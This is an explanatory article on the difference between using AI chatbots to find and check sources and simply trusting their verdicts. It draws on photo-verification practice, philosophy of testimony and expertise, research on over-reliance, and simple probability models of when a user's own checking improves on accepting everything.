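# Using AI to investigate sources versus trusting its verdicts

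## What it means to use an AI as an instrument or to trust its verdict

A person with a question of fact can ask an AI system for a conclusion and believe it, or they can use the system to find, translate, sort and question sources, then draw their own conclusion from those sources. These systems are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it) and can now search the web. Philosophers, psychologists, journalists who verify images and AI safety researchers have all studied the difference between these two uses, often under different names. The difference matters because a user who simply accepts a conclusion also accepts any error in it. But checking takes time and some skill, and a user who insists on it may end up further from the truth than the system was.

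An AI's *verdict* is its answer to the question the user wants settled, such as "this photo is real". A user *relies on a verdict* when they believe it or act on it because the AI gave it. They use the AI *as an instrument* when it finds or processes material but they base their belief on sources or checks that don't depend on the AI's word.

### One photo, two questions

Suppose a neighbour forwards a photo of a street under brown water. The water reaches the headlights of a van, and behind the van are a pharmacy sign, a bridge and a church tower. According to the caption, the river burst its banks in the next town this morning.

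The user uploads the photo to a chatbot and asks, "Is this real?" The chatbot replies, "Yes, the photo appears authentic and is consistent with flooding in the area." The user now believes there was a flood, based on the reply and whatever reason they have for thinking that this chatbot usually gets such questions right. That reason may be good, if somebody has tested the chatbot on many photos of this kind, or it may be only a general impression. The reply also doesn't specify what "real" means. The photo may well be genuine but taken in another town six years ago. Mehandru and Koenig, in *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights*, count this kind of misattribution, where somebody recycles a genuine image with the wrong date, time or place, among the most common pitfalls of online material.

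Now suppose that the user asks instead, "Which details could I check, and where?" The chatbot returns a list of suggestions:

- run a reverse image search, which takes a picture instead of words and finds other copies of it, and look for the oldest copy
- compare the tower and the bridge with street-level images of the town
- look up the pharmacy
- see whether the shadows and the weather fit this morning
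- find the water agency's reading for the river

The user spends fifteen minutes on these checks. They find no copy of the photo from before this morning, the tower is in the right place relative to the bridge, and the river gauge shows a sharp rise at dawn. The user believes in the flood again, this time because of a map, a gauge and some dates. The belief would be just as well founded if the list of checks had come from a stranger instead of the AI. Much of the list could have come from the photo checklist of First Draft (2017), an organisation that trained journalists in verification. That checklist includes landmarks, weather, shadows and the search for the earliest version.

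The second route isn't necessarily better. The user might mistake one church tower for another, or miss an older copy that the chatbot would have recognised, and so reject a true caption or accept a false one. The two routes differ in what supports the user's belief, and therefore in what would have to go wrong for it to be false.

### Sources, evidence, provenance and leads

A *source* is something outside the AI's answer that bears on the question and that the user can inspect, such as a web page, a map or the neighbour who sent the photo. *Evidence* is whatever in a source makes a conclusion more or less likely, here the position of the tower or the date on a post. Lawyers use the word more strictly. Under the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual by the United Nations human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, investigators should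 use "evidence" only for proof of fact in an investigation or a hearing, not for information in general.

An item's *provenance* is who made it, when and where, and how it reached the person looking at it. Investigators can rarely trace it all the way back. OHCHR recommends the phrase "first copy found online" over "first copy online", because the original may have disappeared and people may have shared the picture by email or in private groups before anyone posted it publicly. The user with the flood photo has therefore established only that no older copy turned up.

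A *lead* is a suggestion about where to look, and it carries little weight until somebody checks it. Mehandru and Koenig use "lead information" similarly, for information that brings investigators to potential evidence such as a witness or a document. Every item on the chatbot's list was a lead. If the pharmacy had not existed, the user would have lost a minute or two and learned something about the photo.

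### From a lead to a bare verdict

An AI's output can range from a list of places to look to a plain "yes", with several kinds in between. The table orders them by how much of the work of reaching a conclusion the AI has done.

| What the AI supplies | In the flood example | What the user takes on the AI's word |
|---|---|---|
| A lead | "Compare the tower and the bridge with street-level images." | That this is a sensible place to look |
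| Quoted passages | The text of three posts that carry the photo, with their dates, and the agency's gauge reading | That the quotations are exact and that nothing weighty is missing |
| A summary | "Several posts from this morning carry the photo, and the river is high." | The above, plus the paraphrase and the choice of what to mention |
| A reasoned recommendation | "The tower, the dates and the gauge all fit, so treat the photo as genuine." | The above, plus the weighing, unless the user repeats it |
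| A bare verdict | "Yes, it is real." | Everything |

In *evidence-only assistance*, an AI shows the user its search results and quoted passages but withholds its reasoning, rating and confidence. The user therefore has to draw their own conclusion.

A summary can differ a good deal from the passages it is based on. In *SIFT for AI*, Mike Caulfield, an educator who devised a widely taught method for checking online claims, describes an exercise he gives his classes using a news story about chocolate and memory. Students follow a link from the AI's answer to a news page, and from there to the journal article. The article's highlights mention flavanols, a group of compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate. A student who stopped at "chocolate helps memory" would have had no hint that "chocolate" had replaced "flavanols".

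A reasoned recommendation is harder to classify than the other outputs because it depends on what the user does with the reasons. A user who checks them is close to using the AI as an instrument, while one who only reads them and finds them sensible has accepted a verdict. Many interfaces also show several of these outputs on one screen. The fact-checking display in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) first gives the AI's verdict and its certainty, then an explanation that highlights which parts of the evidence raised or lowered that certainty. The evidence itself is behind buttons that the user may click or ignore, so one person can use the display to check the evidence and another can use it only to get a verdict.

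Users don't need to take every step of an investigation for every question. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield treats each further step (asking for context, then for evidence on both sides, then looking for better sources) as useful even if the user stops there. He recommends continuing when the user plans to share the claim, when something is at stake, or when the claim has stirred a strong emotion. All three reasons might apply to the flood photo if the user has family in the town.

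### The small verdicts inside a search

A chatbot with web search turns the user's question into one or more search queries, reads the results, often sends narrower queries based on them, and then writes an answer with links to some of the pages. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes this process. A Google guide for website owners calls using retrieved pages to write an answer "retrieval-augmented generation", and splitting one question into several simultaneous searches "query fan-out". OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and tells users to open a cited source and check whether it supports the answer.

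Each stage of that loop involves a judgement that the user did not make. If the system searches only for news of this morning's flood, it will probably miss a six-year-old copy of the photo. It also puts some of the pages it finds at the top and leaves others out. OpenAI ranks results by several factors intended to favour "relevant, reliable information", and Google sets a higher bar for supporting sources on questions about health or money. Judging a page relevant or reliable is also a conclusion, though about a smaller question than the one the user asked. A person who asks only for sources has already accepted a dozen or so of these conclusions before opening the first page.

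Caulfield thinks that users should make more use of this sorting. In *Look before you leap*, he argues that when people land on a poor source, the problem is more often relevance than reliability. A search for vitamin K and eczema returns journal articles, forum posts and shops that sell skin cream, each of which is the right result for some other searcher. Users can now ask an AI for medical associations only, or ask whether a journal has a good reputation, before clicking on anything. This probably saves people from some bad pages, but users also see the AI's opinion of a source before they see the source itself, and they may never read a page that the AI has described as marginal.

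Search engines have ranked pages for decades, but older ones left users to read and summarise the pages themselves. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) observe in *AI as Part of Self* that an AI system can combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface, which gives the user fewer occasions to notice that a judgement took place.

### What instrument use still takes on trust

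So a person who uses an AI as an instrument still trusts it, but for different things. The user with the flood photo no longer needs the chatbot to be right about the flood. The user does need the following to hold:

- The search was wide enough to have found an older copy if one exists.
- The quotations match the pages they come from.
- The translation is right. If the oldest copy sits on a Romanian page and the AI renders "last winter's flood" as "this winter's flood", the user will draw the wrong conclusion from a perfectly good source.
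- Nothing important is missing, such as a reply under the post in which somebody points out that the pharmacy closed years ago.

Some of these four are harder to check than others. The user can check a quotation in seconds by opening the page and looking for the words. Checking a translation requires a second translation program or, better, someone who reads the language. Breadth and omission are much harder to check because no page lists what the search missed. The user can search again in other words or ask for material that supports the opposite conclusion, but has to stop at some point. An AI could in principle mislead a careful user with exact quotations from genuine pages by leaving out pages that contain contrary evidence.

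Professional investigators address part of this by keeping records. OHCHR classes translation and the merging of data sets as processing, and asks investigators to work on copies, document what they did, and watch for bias when an algorithm does the processing. Someone else can then process the original again and compare the results.

### The use decides, not the wording

Suppose an AI's answer is "This photo shows the flood of 2019." A user who reads it and tells a neighbour to stop spreading old pictures has relied on the AI's verdict. Another user looks up news coverage of the 2019 flood and finds the photo there, credited to a photographer. That user treated the answer as a lead, which would have been useful even if the year had been wrong. Philosophers draw a related distinction between treating something as an informant, whose honesty and competence are in question, and treating it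 as a mere source of data, like a thermometer. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) applies this distinction to AI.

A request for evidence can also end in a verdict. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, describes an example from Caulfield in which a user asks Google's AI search for the evidence for and against a photo being a real picture of a woman named Shirley Slade. The reply opens with compelling evidence on both sides and ends with a firm conclusion that the photo is fake. A reader who skips to the last line has received a verdict, as has a user who gets an answer with ten links and opens none of them.

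Whether an AI's answer is a verdict also depends on the question. "That is the tower of St Michael's" is a verdict for someone who only wants to identify the tower, but a lead for someone who wants to know about the flood.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* here means following an AI when it is wrong and doing worse than one would have without it. *Under-reliance* means not following an AI when it is right. Suppose the user had doubted the caption because the van's number plate looked foreign, but dropped the doubt when the chatbot confirmed the photo. If the photo was old, the user over-relied on the chatbot. If the chatbot had instead correctly said the photo was old and the user had dismissed this, that would be under-reliance.

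Researchers define over-reliance in slightly different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) counts any acceptance of incorrect AI advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which the user first decides correctly and then switches to follow incorrect advice. If an AI endorses a false caption that the user would have believed anyway, the user over-relied under the broader definition but not under the stricter one, because the advice changed nothing. When a user's first decision matches the advice, an observer cannot tell whether the user relied on it.

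Reliance also differs from trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior, regardless of how the person feels about the system. For example, someone in a hurry may follow a chatbot's advice even if they distrust it.

Raees and Papangelis describe reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this standard, a user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying, however good the results are. This may not be the right standard. If the system is right much more often than the user, and the user cannot tell which answers are wrong, accepting all of them may be the best policy available.

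That situation is the starting point of *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks where the supervisor is less able than the system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes the basic idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably, for example by having a person judge a debate between two AI systems. The question about the flood photo can be simplified in a similar way, on a smaller scale. Most people cannot tell by looking whether a picture is genuine, but they can check on a map whether a church stands to the left of a bridge.

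## Philosophical arguments about testimony, instruments and deference

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, often sort beliefs by their source, such as the senses, memory, reasoning or *testimony*, which means believing something because somebody else told you. What a good belief requires depends on its source. For example, a witness has to be honest, but honesty is irrelevant to whether a thermometer works. A chatbot produces sentences, as a witness does, but it is a machine, and philosophers disagree about which of the two it resembles more. They also disagree about how far people should defer to a source that is usually right instead of using their own judgement, a question debated about human experts long before chatbots existed.

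In this literature, "instrument" mostly means something like a clock or a thermometer. A person who believes it is 26°C because a thermometer reads 26°C has accepted the reading without checking it. An "instrument-based belief" in this sense is therefore closer to trusting an AI's verdict than to using AI to investigate sources.

### Thermometers and witnesses

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, starts from two conditions that the philosopher Ernest Sosa set for justified beliefs based on instruments. The instrument must in fact be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is. That basis can come from experience or from other people's recommendations. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, explains why Sosa requires more for instruments than for eyesight. People may trust their senses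 by default, because those senses evolved to be mostly reliable, but they need a reason to trust a device. That reason grows stronger each time the device is right.

Chatbot users may have less evidence of the chatbot's reliability than they think, because they can mistake unchecked answers for correct ones. Someone who gets the wrong date for a treaty may never find out, whereas someone with a faulty thermometer will notice the mistake on stepping outside.

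Freiman argues that accounts like Sosa's deal with signals and so don't suit machines that use language. The fuel in a tank causes the gauge's needle to point to half, so we need only ask whether the gauge works and whether the driver can read it. A chatbot's answer is a statement whose content may be false or sexist, and an account of signals and how people read them leaves that content out. Such accounts also treat the user as acting alone, although the answer depends on algorithms and on data from many other people.

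Theories of testimony do deal with content, but they come with conditions that a machine seems unable to meet. Freiman lists three common ones:

- The testifier intends to tell the hearer something.
- Others can hold the testifier responsible for its truth.
- The hearer can trust the testifier, in a sense of "trust" that most of these philosophers reserve for people.

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker classes automated train announcements as fake testimony, even though they sound like a person making statements. Freiman rejects the idea that a chatbot's answer is the joint testimony of everyone whose writing went into its training data, because those people never intended to testify.

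Freiman therefore proposes a third category, *technology-based beliefs*, for beliefs that come from a non-human source in natural language. Iizuka objects that nobody has yet explained when a belief in this category is justified, so the category doesn't help a user decide whether to believe a chatbot. Christopher Green instead counts a machine's output as testimony if the hearer's side of the exchange is the same as it would be with a human speaker. Freiman replies that this obscures the difference between humans and machines, since it would attribute intentions and responsibility to machines.

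This dispute is partly about whether the word "testimony" applies to chatbots, and settling that would not show whether their answers are true. But the conditions on human testimony matter in practice because they are part of why hearers can expect the truth. A witness who lies risks punishment, and a careless colleague loses their reputation. If none of this applies to a chatbot, the grounds for believing it must come from elsewhere, most obviously from its record on similar questions.

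### Taking an answer at face value

Iizuka suggests looking at the recipient rather than the machine. Someone who takes an output at face value regards the source as a testifier, while someone who infers something else from it regards the source as an instrument. The same chatbot can be either, and so can a human being.

Iizuka develops Green's focus on the recipient through a puzzle about clocks. Freiman and Boaz Miller had argued that no clock is perfectly accurate, so on Sosa's conditions nobody could justifiably believe that it is 1:55:06 by looking at one. Iizuka answers that people who look at the clock conclude only that it is about 1:55, which means they are always interpreting. Iizuka keeps a clock at home that runs ten minutes fast, and on seeing 1:55 correctly believes that it is 1:45. The user therefore needs an instrument to have *stability*, a constant relation between its output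 and the world. A clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast lacks this stability and is useless. The user must also have good grounds for believing that the instrument is stable, and a reliable way of getting from its output to the belief.

People can use human testimony in the same way. Iizuka imagines a man who sees all colours reversed and sincerely reports that the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him for some time can conclude from this that the sky is blue. The chatbot example is translation into Japanese. At the time, ChatGPT often translated "defeat", a technical term in epistemology, with a word for losing a battle or a lawsuit. A translator who had seen this many times could substitute the right term and get a good text from an unreliable source.

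The flood photo example shows the use and limits of Iizuka's criterion. Suppose the user has noticed, over many photos, that the chatbot answers "authentic" whenever a picture shows no signs of editing, whatever the caption claims. On reading "the photo appears authentic", the user concludes only that nobody has edited it. By Iizuka's criterion, this user regards the chatbot as an instrument, and the inference is sensible if the pattern is stable. But the belief that the photo is unedited still rests entirely on the chatbot's output, so the user is wrong if the chatbot missed a skilful edit.

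Now suppose another user reads in the chatbot's answer that the river rose at dawn, takes this at face value, and then opens the water agency's page and sees the rise. This user first treated the chatbot as a testifier, but after the check they would keep the belief even if the chatbot had made up its figure. So Iizuka's distinction is about how a person gets from an output to a belief, and it leaves open whether the belief could be supported without the AI. A user who interprets an output skillfully can still be relying on the AI's verdict. The distinction doesn't cover leads, because a user who receives one need not believe anything until they have looked.

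Iizuka thinks that not taking statements at face value is unusual with people but common with chatbots. It would be rude to treat a friend as a measuring instrument, and nobody can ask a friend the same question fifty times in slightly different words, as chatbot users can. Millions of users can also share what they learn about how a system tends to behave. They can even get true beliefs from a mediocre system if they are good enough at telling its true statements from its false ones.

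The weak point in learning a chatbot's habits is that they may change. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) calls chatbots moving targets because developers may retrain or adjust them between conversations, and because their answers vary with the topic and wording of a question. A user who learned a chatbot's habits last year may now be correcting errors it no longer makes. For a translator this is a nuisance, because a bad correction will look odd on the page, but a user who has learned to read a chatbot's "authentic" as "unedited" might get no such warning.

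### Networks that guide a search

Philosophers of science distinguish the *context of discovery*, where someone comes up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, where they support it with evidence. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and its origin doesn't matter if the experiment works. The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that neural networks can likewise supply ideas for scientists to test, and Peters (2024) agrees in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*.

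Duede was answering a worry about *opacity*. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a very large number of values, called weights, which training sets automatically. Anyone with access to the network can read the weights, but in general nobody can translate them into rules a person could understand. Many philosophers conclude that scientists can't properly justify a claim that comes out of such a network. Duede accepts this conclusion for outputs that scientists treat as findings, but rejects it for outputs that only help them decide what to investigate, as long as they justify the result by other means.

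One of Duede's two cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however one bends or stretches the loop without cutting it. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra, and mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but did not know precisely how. In 2021 Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant called the signature from a knot's geometric invariants. Its predictions were correct for about 78% of knots outside its training data, well above chance, which suggested that a connection exists.

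The researchers then measured how strongly the network's error responded to changes in each geometric input. It responded most to the longitudinal translation and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, which describe the geometry close to the knot. The mathematicians used these three quantities to define a new one, the natural slope, and conjectured how it relates to the signature. After constructing knots that violated the first version of the conjecture, they revised it and proved that twice the signature differs from the natural slope by at most a constant times the knot's volume divided by the cube of its injectivity radius, another geometric quantity.

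The proof does not mention the network, so it would be just as good if the network had been right 60% of the time or if the conjecture had come from a dream. A critic might object that the network's opacity did matter, because measuring the influence of each input was a way of looking inside it. Duede answers that the inputs were never opaque, and that the researchers could have found the same three quantities more slowly by trying different combinations of inputs.

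The other case concerns aftershocks. Geophysicists had laws for how large aftershocks get and how quickly they die away, but they were poor at predicting where aftershocks occur. One way to score such predictions is the chance that a place which had an aftershock gets a higher risk estimate than a place which did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best existing theory scored 0.583. DeVries and colleagues (2018) divided the ground into small cells and trained a network on mainshocks and aftershocks. The network scored 0.85, and its risk map had little in common with the theory's. The researchers checked which known physical quantities tracked the network's predictions and found that three quantities describing stress in the rock accounted for nearly all of the variation. Geophysicists had not thought these relevant to aftershocks.

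This case is less clear-cut than the knots, because a theory about earthquakes has no mathematical proof. Duede thinks the theory is supported by its fit with known physics and its success in prediction, not by the network. That seems right but incomplete, because the researchers chose the three quantities for matching the network's output. If the network had picked up some quirk of the earthquake records, the theory could have the same quirk, and only earthquakes from outside those records would reveal it.

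Duede's argument doesn't help when there is no other way to get the result. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, discusses two systems that come close to this: AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and GenCast, which forecasts the weather. A laboratory can determine the shape of one protein, but a biologist who uses thousands of predictions won't check each one. A forecast is useful only before anyone can compare it with the weather. In such cases the output is itself the finding, and the evidence for it has to come from how the system did on other proteins or other days. Rathkopf thinks scientists can draw sound conclusions from these systems, despite their tendency to invent things, if they focus on the phenomenon instead of the data when they assess the outputs. Zakharova goes further and argues that the principles AlphaFold implicitly uses count as scientific knowledge,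 even though no human can read them, as long as they play the right part in the scientific community's work.

Medicine is harder, since a doctor often has to act before another test is possible. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a doctor who believes a reliable but opaque system may still not know the diagnosis. They assume that a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. From the doctor's point of view, the diagnosis could easily have been false, even with good evidence that the system works. This is a real problem for the doctor, who can't tell this case from those in which the system fails, even though a patient might prefer a correct diagnosis to a doctor who knows.

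The context of discovery also carries risk. A network that points a researcher towards three quantities draws attention away from others. As with omissions from a chatbot's search results, the researcher has no way to see which good leads are missing, and a separate proof of the result doesn't reveal them.

### Whether an AI is like an expert

Modern scientists could not work without trusting one another, and John Hardwig made this a topic in philosophy with two papers in 1985 and 1991. One of his examples is a physics article with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all of the work. Either only the group knows the result, or each physicist knows it partly by trusting the others. Hardwig accepts that people can know things in the second way and calls the trustworthiness of colleagues "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Laypeople depend on experts in the same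 way, and Hardwig thinks it can be irrational for them to insist on thinking a matter through for themselves.

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that opaque AI breaks this arrangement. Trust in Hardwig's sense is more than reliance, because trust can be betrayed, and only someone responsible for their actions can betray it. Scientists have always used equipment they don't understand, but they could trust the people who built it and did understand it. Even the developers of a large neural network don't fully understand how it reaches its results. A scientist who uses one depends on something that isn't responsible for anything, and nobody behind it could take full, informed responsibility.

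Peters replies that this standard is too strict. Parents are often liable for what a three-year-old does, even though they don't know what goes on in the child's brain. Scientists don't have full insight into their own thinking either, and the reasons they give for a conclusion may be rationalisations. If responsibility required full understanding, nobody could take responsibility even for their own research. Peters proposes a weaker requirement, that people be able to design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Peters also worries that Koskinen's standard would let AI companies use the opacity of their own products as an excuse.

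Peters seems to be right about responsibility, but the example of the child gives little support for trust. A parent's willingness to pay for a broken window is no reason to believe what the child says. The monitoring and testing that Peters also proposes could give a scientist a reason to believe an opaque system. People can take informed responsibility for a test even if nobody can take it for the system's inner workings. A scientist can then trust the testers in Hardwig's full sense while merely relying on the system. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek have defended a similar position for computer simulations, and Koskinen objects that it replaces trust with reliance. It does, but if accountable people have tested the system well, it is hard to see what the scientist still lacks.

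Some philosophers think that the comparison with experts solves the problem more directly. A patient follows a cardiologist's advice without being able to follow the reasoning behind it. If this is reasonable, they argue, it is also reasonable to follow an AI that is equally opaque and equally good. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, denies that the opacity experts and AI systems share gives laypeople grounds for the same blind trust in both. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer that Boisseau has mistaken the purpose of the comparison. It is meant to show only that an AI could be a source of epistemic authority, one that people have reason to believe on some subject, and not that it is an expert. They add that an AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

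Both positions are compatible with the view that opacity is no reason to trust anything, since a bad doctor is as opaque to the patient as a good one. Patients have other reasons to trust a doctor, such as the doctor's training, the colleagues who would object to malpractice, and the patients who got better. Whether an AI system has any equivalent of these depends on the system. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that the equivalents would be close. Belief in an instrument's reliability is justified differently from belief in an expert's, and for Duede neither justification explains why scientists may rely on deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?*, hold that AI systems lack abilities that an expert needs, but that a person who has properly mastered a system can form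 a "hybrid" with it that does qualify as one.

### How a novice can choose

If people have to depend on experts, they also have to decide which ones. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) considers a novice who faces two experts who disagree, and who can't judge the subject itself. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice could use:

- the arguments that the two experts give, including how well each answers the other
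- the number of other experts on each side
- what people who assess experts think of them, for instance through degrees and accreditation
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman is cautious about relying on the number of experts who agree. If ten disciples would agree with their guru whatever the guru said, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Track records are more promising than they look, because anyone can eventually check some expert claims. A layperson who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

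Most of these tests work less well on a chatbot. Several copies of one model are rather like the guru's disciples, and models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Magnus considers five similar ways in which people judge claims they find online, and argues that nearly all of them fail with chatbots. A chatbot has no authority because, in Magnus's view, it has only a model of discourse and no independent model of the world. Its style is not evidence of expertise, because training teaches it to write like an expert on any subject, whereas people who write like physicists have usually learned some physics. Implausible content is a good reason to reject an answer, but plausibility is a poor reason to accept one, since a chatbot doesn't reliably indicate when it is guessing.

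The next method on the list, *calibration*, means asking a source about things one already knows and, if it answers correctly, trusting it on related questions. Magnus tried this in 2023 with an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. ChatGPT could explain the well-known argument behind the thesis well and still get the thesis itself wrong. In one exchange it credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the name alone shows that the last two should be Rudner and Douglas. Calibration works for human sources because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where the questioner's did, but Magnus thinks this reasoning fails for chatbots. The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus sees little point in asking several chatbots, and questions why anyone who will consult traditional sources should use a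 chatbot at all.

Some of this has dated. Magnus cites two lawyers who submitted invented court cases in 2023 after ChatGPT told them it had found the cases in legal databases, which it could not search. Chatbots can now search the web and link to what they find, which gives people a reason to use them alongside other sources. The point about style has, if anything, become more important as chatbots write better. Applying the point about calibration now requires measurement, since a system's success on one topic may not carry over to the next.

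### The case for giving up one's own judgement

Suppose a user does know that an AI is better than they are at some kind of question. Linda Zagzebski argues that when the authority is human, their belief should then *pre-empt*, or replace, one's own reasons. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces the idea to Joseph Raz's theory of authority. On this view, a patient who learns the cardiologist's opinion should set aside their own hunches about their heart rather than add the opinion to them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls the same view about AI systems with a proven advantage over their users *AI preemptionism*, and sets out the argument for it before rejecting it.

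The argument rests on track records. Suppose that an AI answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, that the user manages 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 questions they will disagree about 34 times, and the AI will be right in 27 of these cases and the user in 7. A user who always follows the AI gets 90 questions right, while one who sticks to their own opinion in a random half of the disagreements gets 80. A weaker judge who overrides a better one therefore makes more mistakes, unless they can tell which 7 disagreements they are right about. Feeling sure isn't enough, because people can also feel sure in the 27 cases where they are wrong.

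Jennifer Lackey thinks experts should be advisers instead of authorities. An adviser offers guidance and, where possible, reasons the listener can understand. The listener then weighs these with everything else they know. Lange places Lackey among the defenders of *total evidence* views, on which an authority's opinion counts heavily but doesn't replace the listener's other reasons. Lackey's main objection to pre-emption is that it leaves people with no protection against bad authorities. A cult member who has set aside all of their own reasons has no way to notice that the leader is talking nonsense.

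In the numerical example, Zagzebski and Lackey would often recommend the same answer, because a user who weighs both opinions properly will still side with the AI in all 34 disagreements. They differ on how confident the user should be. The answer is right about 95% of the time when the user and the AI agree, but the AI is right only about 79% of the time when they disagree. A user who discards their own opinion will be 90% confident either way, which is too confident in the third of cases where they disagree. Weighing everything is better in theory, but Zagzebski's defenders can reply that people are bad at it and will override the AI too often, and that someone who knows this about themselves might do better with a simple rule.

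The numbers also depend on the user being equally good at every question, which is rarely true. If the flood photo shows a bridge that the user saw workers demolish in the spring, the user may well know better on this question than a system that is more accurate on average.

Lange tries to combine the two views. The user defers to a proven AI by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference in any of four situations:

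- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The demolished bridge is an example of the last condition. Lange regards the rule as a total evidence view, though in ordinary cases, where none of the four conditions applies, its results will be hard to distinguish from those of Zagzebski's. The rule is also demanding, because the user must know the system's domain and guess what the system took into account. Lange concedes that few current AI systems qualify for this kind of deference. The closest are narrow systems, such as those that read medical images and have gone through rigorous clinical trials.

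### Replies from understanding, responsibility and unknown reliability

The track-record argument rests on the assumption that a person who asks a question wants a true answer. Often they do, and someone who needs to know whether the road is under water loses little by not understanding why. But people also ask questions to understand something, and a verdict alone doesn't help with that, however accurate it is. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a 2026 interview quoted on the blog digressionsimpressions, compares AI tools to a helicopter that drops you at the destination, so that you miss the benefits of the journey. Duede (2026), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, similarly argues that in mathematics some uses of computation extend the creative use of the field's expertise, while some uses of AI displace it and may make the work less valuable.

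Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, extends the reply from understanding to society as a whole. Hila argues that language models pass on information reliably but have no reflective grasp of what justifies it. People who get correct answers without effort have less reason to grasp the justification themselves, and if enough people stop doing so, a society loses its ability to judge whether its sources are good. Lange similarly worries that specialists who follow an AI for years will lose the skills they would need to catch its mistakes. This is a serious argument against always deferring, but it has less force against deferring on a particular question, and it would apply equally to a very good encyclopedia.

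People who owe others an explanation for their decisions have a reason to look further even when the AI is more accurate than they are. A judge who sends someone to prison owes that person reasons, and "the system is right 95% of the time" isn't specific to the defendant's case. A doctor owes a patient something similar. This doesn't show that the judge or the doctor would reach more accurate conclusions alone. It may be an argument for accepting a few more errors in exchange for decisions that people can explain and contest, depending on what the errors are.

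The argument for deference requires the AI to be better than the user on this kind of question, and the user to have good evidence that it is. The most damaging reply is that users seldom know how accurate either one is. Magnus doubts that a chatbot even has a single rate of true answers, because so much depends on the version, the topic and the wording. Philosophers also disagree about what a good record would prove. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron holds that a sound record can make it appropriate to trust an AI that nobody can explain, while Fan holds that opacity rules this out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

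*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) tries to answer a different objection, raised by Paul Humphreys, that a few egregious errors should lower our opinion of an algorithm however rare they are. In an example Koskinen describes, researchers designed a small, brightly coloured patch that anyone can print and put on a table, and image classifiers then labelled the whole scene a toaster. No person would make this mistake, and a classifier's record on ordinary photos would not reveal it. Average accuracy on such photos is still what matters to someone sorting holiday pictures, but it is the wrong measure for someone judging a photo that a stranger may have altered to deceive them.

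Magnus also considers whether a user could use a chatbot without trusting it, by letting it suggest ideas and write drafts that the user then corrects. To correct a draft, the user has to either believe or check each statement. Authors know which parts of their own drafts are facts and which are guesses, but a chatbot's draft comes without this information. The amount of checking depends on what the user asks for. Five suggestions about where to look require at most five checks, and each check settles something. A two-page draft may contain forty statements, and the user has to decide which are worth checking.

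## Mathematical models of how much checking is enough

Simple mathematical models can help people decide how closely to check a chatbot's answers. They can be used to calculate how accurate a person's checking must be before it improves on the AI's answers, and how many checks a claim should pass before the person accepts it. Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions, so the models are more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting how well a particular user will do.

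### Filtering an AI's claims

In the paper that proposes the face-value criterion, Iizuka also models a user who believes some of a chatbot's claims and ignores the rest. Each claim is true with probability a. The user recognises a true claim as true with probability b, and a false claim as false with the same probability. The user therefore believes a true claim with probability ab and a false one with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), which means that an accepted claim is true with probability

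ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, this is 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. So about 93% of what the user ends up believing is true, even though the chatbot is wrong 40% of the time.

With a better chatbot and a weaker user (a = 0.95, b = 0.7), the user sorts fewer claims correctly by checking than by accepting everything. Out of 1,000 claims, 950 are true and 50 are false. The user accepts 665 true claims and 15 false ones, and rejects 285 true claims and 35 false ones. Checking raises the share of accepted claims that are true from 95% to about 98%, but the user sorts only 700 claims correctly, compared with 950 for someone who accepts everything.

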